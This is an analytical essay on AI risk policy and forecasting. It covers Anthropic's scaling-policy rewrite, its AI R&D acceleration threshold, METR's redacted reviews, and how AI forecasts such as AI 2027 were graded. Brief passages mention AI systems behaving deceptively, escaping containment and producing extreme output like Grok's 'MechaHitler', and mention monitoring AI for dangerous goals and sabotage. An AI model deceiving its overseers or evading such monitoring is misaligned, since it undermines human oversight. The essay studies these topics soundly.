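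His most interesting reason is that the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If the company declared that a model had reached one of the higher levels, the policy would have forced it to slow down or stop, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted its assessments to be free of that pressure.

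This is one insider's testimony in favor of a change he wanted, but it reflects badly on his employer, and Anthropic's own log makes it more credible. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Pressure can affect such assessments even if nobody lies. Like the researchers Gelman and Loken describe, an evaluator can make a series of defensible choices without noticing that an unwelcome answer would have led to different ones.

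Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant as it did to jailbreaks involving weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, largely because of the policy. Deploying them required help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made it harder for them to refuse. Karnofsky calls the effect on security mixed. The policy led to more hiring and to limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, which make model weights harder to steal, but it may have drawn effort away from duller and broader improvements.

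He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He writes that a runner will finish a 5K faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for the world record. The new policy no longer requires the company to stop training models when a team misses a goal, though the team can expect embarrassment and a poor performance review.

### The case against it

The people who treated the old policy as binding had read it correctly. In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky himself wrote that Anthropic "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed." Anthropic's summary of its October 2024 revision mentions "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." Someone might have joined the company, or argued against stricter laws, because of that commitment. Such a promise is meant to let others rely on it before anyone knows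 whether keeping it will be convenient.

Karnofsky can also point to an exception that METR, which tests AI systems, suggested when it introduced policies of this kind in 2023. A developer could continue if it judged the risks from its competitors unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them, but it was then supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the exception. He decided against it partly because he expected that nobody would react and that other companies would conclude they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

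A critic can answer that companies could draw the same conclusion from the rewrite, and that using the exception would at least have put an admission on record. Version 3.0 keeps some of this duty. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by citing what its competitors are doing, it must explain this in a Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve that report.

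METR's policy staff were concerned about the loss of binary thresholds, which a model has either crossed or not. When a model crosses one, outsiders can ask whether the company did what it promised. That occasion is missing from a series of reports on the overall level of risk, because each report can describe slightly more danger than the last without any of them requiring the company to stop. Space shuttle flights similarly continued while engineers wrote many accurate reports of O-ring erosion.

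Karnofsky calls the worry that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning "fair as far as it goes," but thinks rigid ones can be worse because they may bind a company to measures that turn out not to help. He also denies that Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, noting that he began pushing for the rewrite a year before it appeared. The process was slow, but everything that slowed it was inside the company. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves any change after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The rules require no waiting period, so the company could relax a rule just before it applies.

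Anthropic's behavior suggests a pattern that both sides could accept. The company adopted safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed when doing so was practical. It applied ASL-3 because it couldn't rule out the danger, and it promised reports on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on a subjective judgment about the research threshold. But when a safeguard might have meant stopping for years, the company removed the requirement before declaring that any model had triggered it.

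### A threshold met by expectation

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. In February 2026, the threshold was met if a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not the productivity of researchers. In the July 2026 version, as summarized in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold was met if Anthropic would "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI was a plausible cause of the doubling.

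In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

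*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filings for Anthropic's planned public offering. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had happened to it before. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It wrote that it had based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress," not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a document stating that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

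The policy does not require a pause when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record all critical work on AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing, in which the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications."

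The consequences might have been much larger under the old policy. Since March 2025 it had included a threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress, which people at the company understood to require protection against government-backed thieves. The definitions differ, so it is unclear whether the old threshold would have been met too. But Anthropic dropped the implied pause in February and declared a very similar threshold met less than nine months later. Karnofsky had argued in February that a change at the last possible moment would look worse than a principled revision, and that the last moment "could be relatively soon."

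### Judging a factor of two

The evidence left it unclear whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read METR's findings for October and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed."

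For October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of 2 falls in the middle of that range, so the true figure is roughly as likely to be above it as below. Suppose a company has five defensible ways to measure the speed-up, each with a 50% chance of coming out below 2. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would come out below 2 is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%, and the chance that at least one would come out above 2 is the same. Real measures share many errors, which lowers both chances, but a company that wanted either answer could probably find an honest-looking calculation to support it.

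Beyond the measurement, someone also has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI, how much of the difference AI caused, and, since July at the latest, what to expect from models that don't exist yet. The Bank of England could look up the unemployment rate, though it also had to interpret it.

A company has good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results come out after the research that produced them. If it waits for a clear trend, it will act late, as Anthropic admits it has done. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. If it had published even one of those forecasts with a date and a probability, readers could have graded that forecast in 2027.

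The November announcement fits Karnofsky's view that companies will be more candid when candor has milder consequences. Anthropic declared a threshold met on evidence that would have allowed it to wait, and it is hard to imagine it doing so if it would then have had to stop training models. But companies can also be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which is a different incentive to disclose bad news. And in August, when the consequences were already mild, the company still gave the public a firmer "not yet" than its private analysis supported. Milder consequences seem to have reduced the pressure against candor without removing it. They also make the declaration less useful as a safeguard.

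Having an outside reader helped more clearly. The public learned about the 1.97 figure because METR had seen the private report. In May, METR had also judged that the previous report, published in February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, in part because a survey of how staff used the models had a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's role resembles that of a clinical trial's monitoring committee, but with weaker powers. METR could criticize Anthropic's judgment but not overrule it, and Anthropic could redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," saying that the details could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose the removals, so readers know how much they have to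 take on trust.

### Commitments one would have written in 2020

If companies revise their thresholds as AI approaches them, one response is to use thresholds they could have set before they had a reason to revise them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that AI developers act as if they had written commitments several years ago and honor them now. In its hypothetical list from 2020, developers would pause if AI behaved deceptively, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed "some degree of agentic capabilities," meaning that it could pursue goals by taking actions. AI has now done or nearly done all of these, so under that list developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed.

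The proposal targets a real problem, since something that would have alarmed people in 2020 may seem ordinary once it arrives. But it requires people to know what they would have written back then, and when students in the Nixon study tried to reconstruct predictions they had never made, their guesses leaned toward the actual outcome. Someone who makes the same error about AI will feel that she always expected agents by now and conclude that she would never have treated them as a reason to stop, so the commitment she imagines will be too weak.

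An advocate of a pause can err the other way. He knows which events have happened and can easily persuade himself that he would have chosen them as conditions. His list is suspicious because AI has met, or nearly met, every condition on it. A real list from 2020 would probably have included some events that still haven't happened and others that now seem irrelevant. If the two sides disagree about what a reasonable person would have written then, no document exists that could settle the disagreement.

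The proposal's reply to quibbles about whether AI has really passed these milestones is that developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it isn't definitely so. That may be right, but the argument concerns how to respond to present evidence, and it would be just as strong without the imagined list from 2020.

A more workable version would use written commitments. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. When the company downgraded that threshold in October 2024, it explained that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic may have learned something, or it may have grown used to the idea. A reader can compare the two texts and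 ask what evidence the company gained in the thirteen months between them, without guessing what anyone thought in 2023.

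## What AI forecasters have put on record and how it was graded

In late 2024, people who follow AI were arguing about whether progress had stalled. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, invited anyone interested to forecast the state of AI a year later. Its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* described this as "pre-registering your expectations." The survey was open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and 421 people took part.

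Epoch AI, a research group that published the results with the organizers, describes the forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They forecast scores on five benchmarks, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models are in each of four categories.

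| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; an engineer's reference solution scores 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
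| Cybersecurity risk rises to "medium" | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to "high" | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises to "high" | Medium | 40% chance | No answer |
| Model autonomy risk rises to "medium" | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
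| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

### What the forecasters would probably have forgotten

The revenue forecast is the most instructive miss. The forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, but they underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. By the end of 2025 the companies' growth was common knowledge, and someone who had always expected AI to be important could easily have misremembered expecting that growth too.

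Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She felt she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but she hadn't registered clear predictions then, "so it's hard to say."

The forecasts on the weapons question are the kind that memory distorts most. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise the rating to "high," and the organizers ruled that it had. If that forecaster misremembered the way Fischhoff and Beyth's students did, they would now recall having given about 65%.

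A record can also preserve how sure forecasters were. About a third of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, so these forecasters were if anything too cautious. On revenue, only 58% did, but all the forecasts were for the same year, so one unexpected boom could make most of the forecasters look overconfident.

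### A category that disappeared

The four questions about danger depended on a framework that OpenAI replaced in April 2025. By then OpenAI had rated one model "medium" for cybersecurity and another "medium" for autonomy, which settled those two questions. It stopped rating persuasion, so the question about it has no answer. It also replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with a narrower one for biological and chemical capabilities.

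In May, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) announced that the questions on persuasion and on weapons would both resolve as ambiguous. The organizers later resolved the weapons question as "yes". Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, seems to have met the old standard of giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a weapon. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but the new resolution reversed a published ruling.

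The reversal matters a lot if we grade the median forecasts with the Brier score (lower is better). On the three questions with answers, the forecasts average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Without the weapons question, they average 0.14, which is quite good. If the persuasion question had also been answered, the average over all four would have been about 0.23 for a "no" or 0.28 for a "yes."

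On the prediction site Metaculus, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* shows a forecast of only 10% for the same weapons question. The forecasters may have doubted that AI would become so dangerous, that OpenAI could still issue a rating in a category it had dropped, or both. The 10% figure doesn't show which.

### Missing tasks and moving baselines

The RE-Bench question asked for the best average score on the benchmark's original seven tasks. The forecast of 1.1 was close to the 1.13 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but that score covers only five of the tasks. The model's seven-task average would have been 0.98 if it had scored 0.6 on each of the other two, or 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on each. Epoch AI adds that two other leading models might have done better if someone had tested them.

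An incomplete test doesn't always change how a forecast is graded. The Cybench result comes from a Claude model that solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up, out of 40 in total. With the last task included, the score would have been between 80% and 82.5%, far above the forecast of 62%.

Some of the starting points were wrong too. The organizers told forecasters that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Their revenue baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. The same multiple of the later total would have been about $22 billion, so the old baseline may account for around two-fifths of the miss.

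### A new model in the middle of the survey

In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had scored 24% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement had forecast scores for the end of 2025, and o3 beat their median forecast within weeks.

The survey's most accurate forecast, 40% on FrontierMath, pooled answers given before and after the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was about 30 points below the final score, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. If more people had answered early, the combined forecast would have been lower and looked worse, even though no one's judgment would have been different.

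The date also affects individual rankings. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists one staff member who took part as 41st out of 413, but 8th among the 138 who answered before the announcement.

The announcement also made the baselines unclear. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, but o3's best score was about 19% in Epoch AI's tests, which also supplied the final result. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count that score because o3 was allowed five attempts at each problem, but the published results list it as the later baseline.

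### A result revised after publication

Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% and noted the change. The revision raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to about 13. It could also change who won bets on the prediction site Manifold, where people traded play money on ranges of scores, because it moved the answer from the 60–70% range to the 70–80% range.

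The company Simular (2025) announced the new figure on December 16, two weeks before the deadline, so the organizers were right to want to include it. It was less clear whether the figure qualified. The rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, didn't allow running a system several times and using the benchmark's automatic grader to pick the best attempt, because the people who set the human baseline had only one try. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes Simular's method, which also makes several attempts but uses a separate AI judge to choose among them without seeing the official grade. The rules permitted other forms of assistance, so the score probably complied. Still, a forecaster could have read the rules in good faith and expected the organizers to reject it.

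The benchmark's developers also revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live websites, which can change at any time. When a trader asked about this, Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey, replied that the original version should decide the question. If the developers couldn't supply a score for that version, he would use his best estimate or give no answer, so a forecast based on the original version might never be checked against a measured score.

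Lifland had also entered his own forecasts. Because he controlled both the resolutions and the scoring method, he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. This removed his chance of public credit for a good score, but his expectations could still have influenced close decisions.

### AI 2027 and the graph with an error

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might advance from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. It estimates a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. It estimates the overall pace at about 0.65.

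One of the predictions concerned METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, a pace at which a year's worth of predicted progress takes about eleven and a half months. But the graph published in April 2025 contained an error and showed a steeper curve. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve, so a year's worth of the progress it predicted would take eighteen months.

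The two grades differ because the authors had made two claims without realizing it. Nobody disputes the measurements. Goldacre and colleagues met the same difficulty in the blood pressure trial that had several conflicting sets of outcomes on file. There is a good case that the authors meant the model's trajectory, but readers saw the graph and could have relied on it. The authors report both numbers, which is the honest way to handle the mistake. A less scrupulous forecaster could have graded whichever version came out better and called the other a typing error. A date on the document would not have prevented this, because both claims date from the same month. Readers needed to know in advance which claim counted. For instance, the authors could have included a short list of predicted values for particular months and stated that the list overrides any graph.

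The overall grade also depended on how the authors averaged the predictions. They averaged over categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They prefer the category averages, which are lower, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. That argument is sensible, and it gave them a lower grade, but Gelman and Loken warn against making this kind of choice after seeing the results.

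The number of attempts allowed also matters for grading the scenario's prediction that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, which didn't specify a number. The authors count the prediction as a clear miss because the best score was 74.5%. But one OpenAI system had reached about 84% if a problem counts as solved when any of eight attempts works.

Most of the scenario is prose, and the authors judged most of the prose to be on pace. Some claims were easy to grade, such as the leading company being three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors concede that the real gap was more like zero to two months. Other claims were more open to interpretation, such as coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs like Slack. The authors didn't see an especially large amount of this, but thought "the spirit of the prediction is correct" because people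 were using agents more autonomously.

The authors had also predicted that ordinary use of AI would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler." A footnote in the scenario had excluded behavior that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's behavior was partly provoked and partly spontaneous, and the authors left open how much it should count against the prediction.

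### What "partial" allows

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades each one as a hit, partial or miss. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. Of the ten from 2025, 2 were hits, 5 were partials and 3 were misses.

A partial is a prediction that was right about the general direction but failed a specific condition, and it earns half credit. The success rate for 2025 is 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half credit for partials. It would be 70% if partials earned full credit.

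A grade of "partial" formally recognizes the defense Tetlock's experts used when they argued that an event had almost happened. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* prints a reason beside each verdict. The authors had predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council did discuss the risks of AI, but the authors could not establish that an attack had prompted the discussion. They still graded the prediction as partial, even though the attack was the interesting part of it.

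They also gave a partial to the prediction that opposition to data centers would sway certain elections in 2026, though the report came out before the November elections and nobody could yet know the outcome. In 2024, they graded a prediction about an investigation connected with that year's US election as partial because "there's still time." In the same edition, they said a prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion to train one model was "not quite yet" true and graded it as a miss.

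The authors also graded some predictions generously. In 2021 they predicted that a new kind of image-recognition model would match the best score on a standard test, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted this as a hit because a Google model scored 89.53% with about a fifth as many. Yet they gave only partial credit to an earlier prediction that at least five startups would form around quantum machine learning, because there were about four.

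The authors say they never edit a prediction after publication. But one prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, and according to their scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds." They counted the prediction as a hit, and the reasons they gave did not include an acquisition.

However, they often grade strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this as a miss in 2019 and did not change it after chips became central to the dispute. They also warn readers to be suspicious of partial grades. Anyone can regrade the whole list because the wording and reasons are public.

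Regrading would not show how good the forecasts were, though, because they have no probabilities. The authors argue that getting half right is respectable for unlikely events. That may be true for some of the predictions, but they also predicted that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's dominance of the chip market, which was not unlikely. A prediction they have made for 2027, which reads in full "AGI 2027," also has no probability.

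### Forecasts for 2026 and harder measurements

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift," meaning how much AI speeds up work on AI. The outcomes will not be known until the year ends.

Other records already suggest that many forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's questions change regularly, so a later model could score lower on a harder set, and the organizers will have to decide which set to use for grading.

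Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of several groups against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. Todd included his own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had dismissed as hype at the time but which also underestimated progress.

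New results keep arriving while surveys are open, as o3's did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked experts, superforecasters and the public in April and May 2026 how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median answers from all three groups were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result for a much-discussed new Anthropic model.

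METR's time horizon has become harder to measure precisely. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported in April that METR's range of uncertainty for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 10 hours and 50 hours would both be compatible with it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more allowance for error in how long the tasks take people. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of how fast the horizon will grow is therefore easier to grade at present than a forecast of what it will be on a given date.

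In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR acknowledged that AI systems' abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

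Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but they also change what a forecast made on the old tasks refers to. Cotra, for example, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and noted that METR would have to write new tasks to measure it. A computer can check whether a program runs, but someone has to decide whether a test design is "useful," so a forecast about the judgment tasks is partly a forecast of what the graders will think.

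*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) relies less on time horizons than *AI 2027* did. It says the method is serviceable but has "huge weaknesses," since nobody knows what horizon would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers. It adds forecasts based on uplift and revenue.

In November they changed their minds much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up by November a chance below 4%. Because they had recorded that number, they could not claim to have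 expected the speed-up, and they listed possible reasons why the model had been wrong.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the new figure is right. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had it redact had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

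## Which features carry over to AI forecasts and which do not

AI Digest told the people who took its survey that they were preregistering their expectations. The comparison with science is an argument from analogy, with three premises:

1. AI forecasters are prone to some failure that people in other fields are prone to as well, such as choosing the test after seeing the result.
2. A particular feature of preregistration or precommitment reduced that failure in those fields.
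3. AI forecasters can have the same feature, under conditions similar enough for it to work.

If all three are true, the feature should help AI forecasters too. They very likely share the failures, since they have the same kind of memory and the same wish to look good. Showing that any one feature reduced a failure elsewhere is harder, because most studies tested several features together. Some features are also much easier for AI forecasters to obtain than others. For example, a forecaster can date her predictions by herself, but she can't make a journal reject people who hide their failed predictions.

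### Dates and publicity

Dating a forecast depends less on other people than the other features do. A forecaster who keeps a dated note and rereads it doesn't have to rely on her memory, whatever the forecast is about.

A forecaster doesn't need a registry to record predictions in advance. For *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, the researchers wrote their predictions to a file before collecting the data and recorded the file's timestamp and hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. The researchers acknowledge that these are their own records, not a third party's, so a skeptic has to trust that the timestamp is accurate. They could have removed most of that doubt by posting the hash publicly before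 collecting the data, which would have shown that the file already existed without revealing the predictions.

Publicity therefore serves a separate purpose, which is to let strangers find a forecast and ask what became of it. Studies of registries can't separate this effect from the effects of expert review or guaranteed publication. Publicity can also deter forecasters, and Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, lets forecasters choose whether to share their answers. His online questionnaire of about 30 questions keeps answers anonymous by default but gives each person a permanent link to share. He also offers to email people every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their answers and tell them how those have held up. These reminders are more useful than publicity to someone who mainly wants to learn from her own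 mistakes.

### Complete lists and exact wording

The best-supported benefit of strict registries is that they make failures visible. An AI forecaster could list every prediction she makes, but nobody can require her to. A drug trial is hard to run in secret because it needs patients, money and an ethics committee's approval, whereas a forecaster can make a prediction in an interview and never mention it again.

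The nearest substitute is to answer questions that someone else has chosen. Carlini lets people skip some, but a reader who sees 12 answers to a list of 30 questions knows that 18 are missing. The forecaster also can't fill the list with easy questions of her own.

Exact wording carries over well. Carlini observes that people with confident opinions about AI tend to say things like "AIs can never reason" and avoid claims that an event could refute, such as that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. The statistical evidence that detailed plans reduce p-hacking is thin, but forecasts need exact wording regardless, because nobody can tell whether a forecast was wrong unless the forecaster specified what would count as wrong.

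The drawback is that an exact forecast depends on a particular test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a benchmark score as depending on seven things: the model, the benchmark, its version, the way testers prompt and equip the model, the computing budget, the grader and the date. A forecast that names only the benchmark and the date leaves the other five unspecified. It may be right to leave out the model, since it probably doesn't exist yet. But a change in any of the other four can change the score even if AI hasn't improved.

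### Checking, amendments and penalties

Medical registries show that a record does little good if nobody compares it with the outcome. AI forecasters have an advantage here, because a well-worded forecast may take minutes to check, whereas Goldacre's team could spend seven hours on one trial. But AI forecasters lack someone whose job is to do the checking. *AI 2027* and the State of AI Report were often strict in grading their own forecasts, but they also had to decide their own close calls. A forecaster can easily fix this by naming a judge when she files her forecast.

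A log of amendments is just as easy to keep, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows why it is useful. On January 14, Cotra had forecast METR's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March 5, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. She now guessed over 100 hours, if the time horizon could still be measured.

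Nobody can grade either forecast until the year ends, and METR has since added much longer tasks, so the measure is no longer quite the one she had in mind. Whatever the result, readers need both forecasts to see that she started the year expecting much slower progress and later changed her mind.

A penalty for deviating is the hardest feature to copy. Journals can refuse to publish a trial that doesn't match its registration, though they rarely do. A forecaster who quietly drops a prediction usually loses nothing. One substitute is a bet, like the one Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made in 2010 about the future of self-driving cars. Lee won when it came due in March 2026, and they discussed it on Lee's podcast. The money probably matters less than having an opponent with a reason to remember the terms. Larger penalties can backfire, as Karnofsky found when the prospect of a pause put pressure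 on Anthropic's risk assessments.

### Only one 2028

A clinical trial can enroll a thousand patients, and other researchers can repeat it, but the year 2028 will happen only once. Forecasts for the same year tend to succeed or fail together, so a complete list of them is less informative than it looks. If a forecaster makes 30 forecasts and the average correlation between their errors is 0.3, they are worth only 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about three, independent forecasts for judging whether she is too optimistic on average.

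She can partly make up for this by forecasting one year at a time for many years, and by choosing subjects that don't all depend on the same few companies. But it will be a long time before anyone can tell much about her skill from her record.

Preregistration works for forecasts of repeatable laboratory events much as it does in psychology. For *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers trained language models repeatedly from different random starting points and predicted when each would develop an induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They based their predictions on a precursor that typically formed 975 training steps earlier, and the two times had a correlation of 0.977. A simpler rule based on the model's error achieved an equally strong correlation but gave only 50 steps' warning. Because they had many runs, the researchers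 could measure how often their method gave false alarms and test it in a blind, preregistered trial. However, these forecasts concern one component of a model, and forecasts about the world's response to AI can't be tested this way because that response can't be repeated.

### Measurements that someone else runs

Researchers running a trial decide when to take a patient's blood pressure, but most AI forecasters have to wait for someone else to test the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure a new model or may not measure it at all.

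The measurements can also change after publication. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and revised its earlier results. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons grow about 4.6-fold in a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one, so a forecast of sixfold growth could be too high or too low depending on the version. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, so nobody can redo the whole series. A correction to the statistical model, which METR (2026) discussed in March, then cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

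A forecaster can therefore word a forecast exactly and still not control what its terms will refer to. She can reduce this problem by specifying which version of the measure to use and the date on which to check it. The forecast may then be judged against a number that later proves wrong, but neither she nor her critics can wait for a revision that suits them better.

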